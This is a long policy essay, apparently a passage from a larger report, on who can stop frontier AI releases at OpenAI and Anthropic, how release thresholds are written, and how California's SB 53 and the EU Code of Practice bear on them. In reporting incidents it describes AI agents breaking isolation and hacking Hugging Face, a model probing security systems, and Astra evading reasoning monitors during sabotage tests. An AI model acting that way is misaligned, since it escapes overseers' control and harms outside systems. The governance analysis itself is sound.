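In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to show how it meets California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The group says it omits, among other things, the Safety Advisory Group's responsibility for deciding on threat models, thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards. The omission matters because California can penalise a breach of the new document. OpenAI (2026)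 maintains that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. These accounts could both be right, since the Safety Advisory Group may do the same work as before while OpenAI has become less likely to face a penalty for ignoring it.

### What OpenAI promised California and Delaware

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board, has much more power than the advisory group. Its position comes partly from an agreement with California and Delaware. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, while the nonprofit kept control. The two states' attorneys general have powers over charities and could have opposed the plan, but they agreed not to in return for commitments from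 OpenAI. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded these commitments in a memorandum signed with OpenAI that October. Paragraphs 8, 9 and 11 of the memorandum bear directly on release decisions.

Under paragraph 8, the company's directors and the committee's members may consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can outperform people at most work) benefits all of humanity. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest".

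A director deciding about Heron could therefore weigh the vaccine research that a delay would hold up, because it benefits humanity, but not the sales that the company would lose. But she might still count revenue by arguing that OpenAI has to earn enough to stay ahead of less careful rivals, so a profitable launch is good for humanity. The paragraph does not clearly rule this out, and someone who saw only her vote could not tell whether she believed the argument. The paragraph also doesn't mention the Safety Advisory Group, or the chief executive when he makes the first decision as an executive rather than as a director.

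Under paragraph 9, the committee belongs to the nonprofit, not the company, and a contract between the two must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has to send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it. It also has not published the full board resolution of September 2024 that set out the committee's authority, or explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Heron would need the committee's consent before launch or could go ahead unless the committee objected. This matters a lot because the committee's directors are part-time. If they were too busy to look at Heron, a consent requirement would delay the launch, whereas a right to object would let it go ahead.

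Paragraph 11 lets the committee require extra safeguards for a Heron model, or halt its release, even if the model has passed every test and met the risk thresholds. The mission is the only standard for using this power. Dworkin would still call the committee's discretion weak, because it must apply a standard, but a duty to benefit all of humanity is so broad that it would be difficult to show that any sincere decision fell outside it. The paragraph also does not require the committee to act when a model crosses a threshold.

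This looks very much like a veto over the chief executive. The company cannot rewrite a contract with the nonprofit by itself, and the nonprofit can remove the company's directors. If OpenAI broke the memorandum, California could go to court in San Francisco. The committee's authority is less secure against the nonprofit's own board, which defined it and can presumably change it. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change, but it doesn't need his permission. The Preparedness Framework does little to clarify the committee's authority, because OpenAI wrote it six months before the memorandum. It describes a committee that reviews decisions and a board that can reverse them, but doesn't mention a right to approve them.

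Delaware obtained much the same commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). By law, its attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The people Heron might harm therefore have a legal representative of a kind. She receives advance notice of significant changes in how OpenAI is governed, but the commitments do not entitle her to notice of a release.

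### Two formal delays and a release in India

Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Just after the agreements, he told the Associated Press that they largely confirmed the committee's existing powers, including the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether the committee had ever used these powers, because its proceedings were confidential (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*).

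Kolter had to be more forthcoming in 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, it had caused delays by asking for information or more data before its final review, and nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, an otherwise critical report, quotes this testimony, calls it encouraging and counts OpenAI as keeping its promise under paragraph 11.

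The testimony is good evidence that the committee does something, but weaker evidence of how much power it has. Kolter spoke both times of requesting a delay, whereas the memorandum lets the committee require one, and the two are impossible to tell apart while the company agrees to every request. The lack of pushback could mean that the executives accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays they were willing to accept. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Nor does it know whether those models had already passed OpenAI's thresholds, so it cannot tell whether the committee used its wider discretion or only made the company follow its own rules.

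The informal delays may be the more important part of the testimony. If the committee can delay Heron by asking for another laboratory study, it can often get what it wants without making a formal finding that anyone could examine or dispute. This power is useful to a cautious committee, but it leaves little record. Kolter could count the formal requests but gave only a vague idea of the number of informal ones.

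An earlier failure also came up at the same trial. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had put a version of GPT-4 into use in India before OpenAI's internal Deployment Safety Board had reviewed it. Rosie Campbell, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, testified for Musk's side. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reported that she did not think the model itself was a huge risk, but thought the company should "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

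In response, OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to accept that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company that Musk founded. That is a fair point against Musk, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI followed its own procedure. Campbell's concession that the model was not very dangerous is a more useful defence, because it would mean that the release breached the process but did little harm.

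Even so, the episode shows that none of the powers described so far can block a model that never reaches the person who holds them. If another company releases Heron under a contract with no terms on safety review, OpenAI's committee may have nothing left to approve. Anthropic's rule that the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews deployment partnerships is aimed at roughly this problem, but it works only if colleagues show her the contracts before they sign them.

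### What the committee gets to know

The memorandum allows Kolter, who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever the company regularly shares with its directors, along with anything else it gives them about AI safety and security. These rights make him almost as well informed as a director, but they don't cover information that the directors haven't received.

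The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shows how large that gap can be. Not For Private Gain pieced together a timeline, mostly from OpenAI's disclosures. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents meant to be isolated from each other were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what this meant. On June 27, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on July 4. The company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. Agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

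The most important decisions here were to let the tests continue, and staff seem to have made them in the course of ordinary work. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier trouble. If it had not, its power to halt a model made no difference when halting one would have done the most good. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation.

OpenAI has since reduced the discretion of the staff who respond to such alarms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, describes a new monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the responders had to be persuaded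 that a test should stop. The new rule may protect an on-call employee better than any committee, because she can stop an expensive experiment without defending a personal opinion about it. The rule will produce some needless pauses, but these are much less disruptive than wrongly blocking a finished model.

Critics also doubt that the committee has enough staff. When Kolter took on his role under the agreements, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small AI policy group, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company, though it had hired people to give away money. It also cited testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. When asked whether the nonprofit had its own AI safety researchers, Taylor said that the company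 "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so this may not be his whole view of the nonprofit, but his description leaves out its committee's power to halt the company's products.

In its defence, OpenAI can point to the size of its safety staff. Kolter testified at the trial that about 200 people there work on safety, in teams that cover areas such as testing, alignment and investigations (Lopatto and Field, 2026). When asked about two safety teams that the company had dissolved, he said that other teams had taken over some of their research. OpenAI also denies a Financial Times report that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). But all of these people work for the company, so a committee that relies on them will learn about Heron mainly from colleagues of those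 who built it, and may not know what to ask for.

Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. The committee could therefore have its own staff if that board wanted it to. But most members of that board also sit on the company's board, so they would be demanding resources from a company they help run. OpenAI promised these directors annual training on their duties to each body, given by outside lawyers and the company's own chief compliance officer.

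Independence improved somewhat in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. OpenAI had promised that within a year of the restructuring at least one director besides Kolter would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Not For Private Gain had complained that it had not yet named anyone. Christiano's appointment appears to fulfil that promise, since he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He is also openly critical of OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that neither the industry in general nor OpenAI was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He can ask technical questions that most directors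 would not think of, but one more part-time member cannot replace staff.

The committee also depends on employees being willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), they warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, which they dispute. Whoever is right, a researcher with doubts about Heron may now hesitate to take them to the committee.

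### Officers and auditors at other companies

At most other developers, it is hard even to find out who could stop a release. The fullest comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

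One criterion was whether the company has a senior executive responsible for risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25%, because their frameworks mention a related role without describing it in detail. The other companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, xAI and OpenAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, in which employees check whether their colleagues follow the company's procedures. Internal auditors usually report to the board, so that the managers they check cannot suppress the results.

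The study also looked at whether anyone has the job of challenging management. Advisers can do this without the power to block a release, as OpenAI's group does, but they need to know who makes the decision and whether that person must respond to them. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the frameworks leave unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Managers could reject an employee's call to pause and still comply with such a framework, as long as they had considered it.

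These scores rate documents, which can be a poor guide to what a company does. OpenAI's zero for an executive risk officer doesn't reflect its board committee, which has more power to stop a release than most risk officers would. A company might also ignore an impressive framework. The researchers acknowledge that they measured whether companies made a commitment, not how well they carried it out, and that scoring involves judgement. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 75% applies to an older version.

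The low scores for governance are still hard to excuse. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would score 75% in this area, while the median was 20%, the widest gap of any area in the study. Naming the person who can stop a launch requires no new science, and banks and airlines have done this sort of thing for decades. Vague risk thresholds are easier to excuse, because nobody knows how to measure some of the risks of advanced AI and a vague threshold may be the best a company can honestly offer.

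A vague safety framework may protect a company legally. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. If a framework gives a named officer the power to block a release, and the chief executive launches the model over her objection, the state has a specific possible violation to investigate. It is hard to see how a company could violate a framework that says only that senior leaders will take safety into account.

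## Release thresholds written in advance and the judgement they leave

A company that wants its safety framework to bind anyone has to set some of the criteria before it has a model to judge. This is the most direct way to confine discretion, in Davis's sense of setting its limits, because the officer then decides only what the criteria leave open. That can range from very little, if the criterion is a pass mark on a named test, to nearly everything, if the instruction is to release only safe models. The clauses companies use fall between these extremes, and Anthropic's have come to leave much more to judgement since 2023.

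### Rules and standards

Louis Kaplow, an American scholar of law and economics, analysed this choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). With a rule, lawmakers settle what the law requires before anyone acts. With a standard, they leave much of that for a judge or official to settle when applying the law to a case. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A court enforcing the ban has to work out what speed was excessive on that road in that weather, and a legislature setting a speed limit has to do similar work in advance.

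Kaplow compared the work of settling what a requirement means in advance with the work of settling it case by case. A rule usually takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it saves work when similar cases come up often. Suppose a company needs 30 weeks of expert work to agree on a precise biology test, and one week to apply it to each model. A standard takes two weeks to write, but specialists then spend six weeks on each model arguing about whether it meets the standard. Over *n* models the rule takes 30 + *n* weeks and the standard takes 2 + 6*n*, so the rule takes less total work from the sixth model onward. If the test goes out of date after four models, the company has to write a new one before the first has saved any work overall.

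Accuracy is harder to compare. Rules are not necessarily cruder than standards, because, as Kaplow pointed out, a rule can be as detailed as its author likes and an official can apply a standard crudely. The advantage of a standard is that the officer applying it has seen Heron, which the rule's author had not. The advantage of a rule is that engineers who know the threshold can build safeguards to meet it from the start, whereas under a standard they have to guess what the officer will want. A standard that the officer would apply perfectly might therefore produce less safe models than a cruder rule that the engineers could follow for a year.

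In the speeding example, a court rather than the driver decides what "excessive" means. At an AI company, the people who wrote the standard usually also interpret it, and their employer wants to launch the product. This is a reason to prefer rules in safety frameworks even where a court could manage well with a standard.

### From pass marks to strong arguments

The clearest rule would forbid Heron's release if it scored above, say, 60% on a named biology test. The officer would only have to check that the testers had run the test properly. Anthropic's first policy set some figures of this kind for its testing methods, requiring testers to use 1% of a model's computing budget to draw out its abilities and to leave a sixfold buffer below the threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with general requirements, because specific methods went out of date and nobody could say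 with confidence how large the buffer should be. It also stopped relying on tests chosen beforehand and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, because its best tests changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve them in advance.

OpenAI still sets scores in advance, but reviewers combine them with holistic judgement. It calls the warning scores that Heron's engineers used "indicative thresholds", and they mainly affect how much work it takes to clear a model. If Heron stays below all of them, the reviewers may conclude without further study that it has not reached High. If it exceeds one, the framework does not expressly permit them to clear it at once, but they can order a deeper study and rely on that. This is a sensible way to use scores that nobody fully trusts, though it leaves the outcome open.

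A threshold that contains a number can also be a standard, even though it looks like a rule. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI doubles the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at double the rate would bring roughly an 81-fold gain, because two years of progress would fit into one. But the company also has to judge whether AI could plausibly account for much of the doubling, and nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without it. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. The second revision came after staff asked whether a model would cross the threshold if progress stayed steady but would have slowed without AI. The company decided that it would not, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

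OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe risks is much closer to a pure standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the phrase "doesn't really say anything", because it would suit any level of danger equally well. OpenAI gives examples of useful evidence, such as how often hired testers get past a model's refusals and how quickly staff fix a known weakness, but warns readers not to treat them as a checklist.

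Anthropic's "strong argument" is also a standard, though it gives the officer more guidance. For the kind of biological danger Heron poses, a developer should argue that the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use it or steal its weights. An officer can therefore reject an argument that ignores theft. But she has little guidance on how strong the argument must be, and Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks outside bodies should eventually decide which arguments are good enough. For now, the standard is mainly part of the industry recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

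### Why Anthropic gave up its fixed levels and its pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its policy to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a certain capability. ASL-2 was the ordinary level, ASL-3 was the next one up, and the company left the higher levels largely undefined. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if necessary.

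Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the original idea with METR in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalled that one aim was to create "forcing functions", meaning deadlines that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic says this part succeeded, because the need to meet ASL-3 pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons.

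The thresholds themselves worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that a model clearly crossing one would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models entered what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

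Anthropic's other main reason was competition. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers went on, they would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. As an example, it cited a RAND report which found that protecting model weights from the most capable state attackers was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose. Instead, it decided to drop the implied promise to pause and the lists of safeguards for future levels, and to publish regular Risk Reports and non-binding safety goals.

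GovAI was critical at first but became cautiously favourable. Its researchers thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible sign of danger, whereas a report that admits a high risk but defends the release will attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their promises without publishing anything in return. Still, they had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not keep. They added that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause.

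Anthropic's two main reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a good reason to replace fixed lists and scores with arguments, but Anthropic could have done that and kept its promise to pause whenever the argument failed. Only the competitive reason supports dropping the promise. That reason would apply even if the tests were perfect, and it depends on a prediction about rivals that outsiders cannot easily check. GovAI accepted that the competitive problem was real but thought that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be campaigning harder for regulation that would bind everyone.

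### Allowances for less careful rivals

The old promise always had exceptions. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer coming close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception a great deal. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk. The company would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

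The rewrite moved this reasoning out of the footnote. Previously, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with more modest safeguards and promises stronger ones if it has a clear lead or if competitors can show they have contained the risk. When marginal risk helps justify a decision and the total risk from the industry is high, Anthropic must publish what it knows about rivals' models and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public.

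OpenAI allows an adjustment only after it has rigorously confirmed that another company has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The last condition is the most useful because it sets a minimum. That minimum is low if the rival has almost no safeguards, but it stops two cautious companies from using each other as an excuse to keep weakening their safeguards.

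However, the same framework lets reviewers use marginal risk less conspicuously. When they decide whether Heron's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a danger, OpenAI tells them to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, and it attaches none of these conditions. A reviewer who thinks a rival's model has already made the world more dangerous could therefore accept weaker safeguards for Heron as part of her ordinary judgement, without announcing it. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring reviewers to record whether they would have reached the same conclusion if the rival's model did not exist.

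### Stronger safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy then in force required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it.

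This clause removed much of the officer's discretion, though it made no measurement more precise. Two experts might disagree for months about whether Heron meaningfully helps a novice but quickly agree that they cannot rule it out, and the policy specified what to do in that case. The officer still had to judge whether the evidence was reassuring enough, but she could not cite a lack of proof as a reason to do nothing.

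Anthropic later said that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, so defaulting to them by mistake would have meant some unnecessary filtering and security work, not a cancelled product. The same default would be far more expensive if the next step were to stop training.

The company also kept control over what the stricter level required. A revised policy that took effect on May 14, shortly before the launch, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, meaning people who had lasting access to the systems that run the models or could request temporary access. Anthropic reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the refusals than from theft by an employee. That may well be right, but when a company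 changes a requirement a few days before it first has to meet it, outsiders cannot tell whether the company corrected the standard or fitted it to what it had managed to build.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

OpenAI took a similarly cautious step in February 2026, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. This was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, although the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* acknowledged that there was no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the threshold. The argument that followed was over which safeguards this rating required.

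The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or acting against their wishes. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed these safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked this autonomy. It called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

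The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. Its table lists each threshold's risks in one column and the required safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the risk column, where OpenAI explains how an autonomous model might get around the company's controls. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, and it doesn't mention autonomy. OpenAI can argue that the risk column shows the safeguard's purpose, and that applying the safeguard where it serves no purpose is wasteful. That is a reasonable way to read a statute, but OpenAI has a weaker claim to it because it wrote the text and profits from that reading. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it for much the same reason.

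Less was at stake than either side suggested. An appendix to the framework lists several ways to show that misalignment safeguards are adequate, including showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI could have relied on the model's lack of autonomy, but it would have had to set out the evidence in a safeguards report that its reviewers found sufficient, whereas on OpenAI's reading the lack of autonomy meant that the requirement never applied.

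This difference matters because the evidence was weak. OpenAI told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy" in proxy tests and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had therefore chosen more safeguards when in doubt about cyber ability but fewer when in doubt about autonomy. A framework with a general default for uncertain cases, like the one Anthropic used in 2025, would have prevented this.

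Whichever reading is better, OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the clause before the release. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode "especially embarrassing" because California's law lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

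### GPT-6 Astra and the instruction to halt

OpenAI's framework has what looks like a hard rule for models that reach the Critical level. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI wrote this in April 2025, it had no such standard and no such model, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

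Some critics thought OpenAI's models reached the company's Critical threshold in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) quoted Calvin, who thought the models looked "awfully like" they met the criteria, and Johnston, who agreed on "a plain reading". A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. One successful break-in doesn't clearly satisfy the first test, but it comes close to the second. OpenAI maintained it had assessed its earlier models at the High level.

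Astra was a separate model and was not involved in that attack. When OpenAI announced on August 7 that it could not rule out a Critical rating, it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that on August 18 the work not yet moved to the new controls was still paused, as was a large training run that OpenAI had held back since the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

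The evidence for the rating was strong. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws only recently made public. On this test, Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of an operating system.

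OpenAI slowed down considerably but did not halt all work. OpenAI says that it paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. In August it stopped the activities that did not meet the new requirements and let others continue. The incident, more than the rating, seems to have caused the longest interruptions. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the framework required the slowdown, and that Anthropic had dropped a comparable promise six months earlier. A written instruction to halt probably made it harder for OpenAI to carry on as before.

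Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction depends on two things that the framework leaves unclear. One is when the duty begins. If it begins only when the company concludes that a model is Critical, OpenAI already had its new controls in place and may never have needed to halt. If a serious possibility is enough, the duty began by August 7. The framework partly supports this stricter reading, because it requires extra safeguards during development for any model the company forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI had also treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High when that was only a possibility.

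The other is what it means to "specify" a standard. On August 7 OpenAI published a list of controls that included isolated testing, limits on network access, encryption of the model's weights and constant monitoring. The list might count, since the framework doesn't say who must specify the standard, where, or in how much detail. Not For Private Gain does not think it should, and complained that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without updating the framework and was improvising its safeguards "at the moment of need". Although the clause clearly requires a halt, the condition for ending it is so open to interpretation that the clause works as a standard rather than a rule.

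Writing the requirements late has some merit, because they can reflect what a company has recently learned. By August, OpenAI had the Hugging Face incident to draw on, and it used the hardest tasks from the test that had gone wrong to see whether a model that could not solve its task would attack the surrounding security systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those systems in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. Nobody could have designed this test in April 2025. A standard lets the requirements change in this way, and eWeek quoted Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that they "vary with the level of risk that we see".

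But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI chose a demanding standard or one that Astra could already meet. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it gave no pass mark. Doing better than a model rated High doesn't show that the safeguards are good enough for one rated Critical. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk". It uses the same phrase for the High level, which AI Lab Watch had objected to.

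One safeguard had even become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling the written reasoning that the company monitors. When testers told it to, it could sometimes evade the monitors while carrying out sabotage. The framework requires the case for the safeguards to hold up despite any such ability the company discovers. OpenAI answered that Astra was much less inclined to break security restrictions, and that it regarded monitoring as a second layer of protection. This may be a good answer, but it relies on a prediction about how the model will behave instead of something the company can partly observe. A fixed rule that monitoring must not get worse from one model to the next would have blocked the release, perhaps wrongly, since Astra was safer in most of the other ways OpenAI measured.

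### When a company's own criteria become law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which Nolan summarises as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must describe their thresholds and safeguards, but they can largely choose them, and they can change them if they publish the changes and their reasons. The legislature has therefore written very few release criteria itself, but it has made companies answerable for the ones they write and forbidden misleading statements about whether they comply.

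The European Union goes further. Its AI Act places duties on the developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. A company that signs the Code must define measurable levels of risk, state in advance which are acceptable and go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within the acceptable levels. The kind of vague framework that is hard to violate in California would therefore not meet the Code. The company must also give the EU's AI Office its framework and a report on each model. The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the Act up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

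Both laws change the officer's position. If Heron crosses a threshold in a framework with legal force, a chief executive who wants to launch it without the required safeguards has to consider a fine as well as the officer's objection. The officer also has less freedom to be lenient, because she may have to justify a generous reading of a clause to a state lawyer who has no stake in the launch.

But a company that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Both leading companies now keep a separate document for regulators. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework, and OpenAI's is the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. OpenAI's document covers some subjects that its Preparedness Framework does not track, including harmful manipulation. But Not For Private Gain found that it leaves out the Safety Advisory Group's responsibilities and the instruction to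 stop development at the Critical level. It also applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, whereas the older framework covers internal ones too. OpenAI had previously said that it would work with outside testers when it judged deeper testing necessary and suitable testers were available. Under the new document, it only "may solicit and obtain input".

So if a later model reaches the Critical level and OpenAI does not halt, California may find it hard to penalise the company for breaking the instruction to halt. The company could still face legal trouble if it had told the public it was following the instruction. Companies can reasonably keep some internal practices out of a legal document, since a company that risked a fine for every ambitious goal it missed would soon stop setting them. But an instruction to halt is a poor choice to leave out, because it matters most when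 the company badly wants to ignore it.

### Criteria that go stale or invite gaming

The standard objection to fixed criteria is that they become outdated and that people learn to get around them. Anthropic's experience supports the first point. Its quick biology tests stopped being informative once its models could pass most of them. An early threshold also required stronger safeguards once a model reached a set level of ability to copy itself and survive independently. The company later decided that this level did not call for them, and downgraded the threshold in 2024. Under the original rule, an officer would have had to block models that the company no longer considered dangerous enough to stop.

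Training a model to score just below the limit is only one form of gaming. A model may have seen the test questions, as OpenAI feared with Astra, or may deliberately do badly. Reviewers may also avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold because of what would follow, as GovAI worried they would under Anthropic's old policy. A more precise test would make this last kind of evasion harder, since reviewers can explain away an impression more easily than a number.

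Companies can game standards too. A company that has to produce a "strong argument" can hire people who are good at writing them and choose which evidence to put first. Because no one has defined what counts as a failed argument, the company can keep revising until its own safety officer is satisfied. These revisions sometimes improve the document without improving the safeguards.

The best reply to the objection is that the parts of a framework go out of date at different speeds. Particular test questions may last only months, so a company should expect to replace them. OpenAI did this when it built a new test from recently disclosed flaws without changing its definition of Critical. To prevent cheating, the company could choose the replacement test and its warning score before it sees the new model's results. A description of the dangerous ability can last longer, especially if it compares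 models with something fixed, as OpenAI's does with the tools of 2021. If the company instead compared each model with the one before, small steps could add up to a very dangerous model without any of them looking significant.

The instruction for cases of doubt goes out of date more slowly than the rest of a threshold policy. A rule that the company must add safeguards whenever it cannot show that a model is below a threshold doesn't depend on any particular test, and it becomes more useful as the tests get worse. It worked in May 2025 partly because the safeguards were ready and fairly cheap. If the rule instead requires the company to halt development, it could stop work for months over a danger that turns out not to exist, and reviewers will be under much more pressure to say that they have no doubts.

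## Releases blocked by the US government without published criteria

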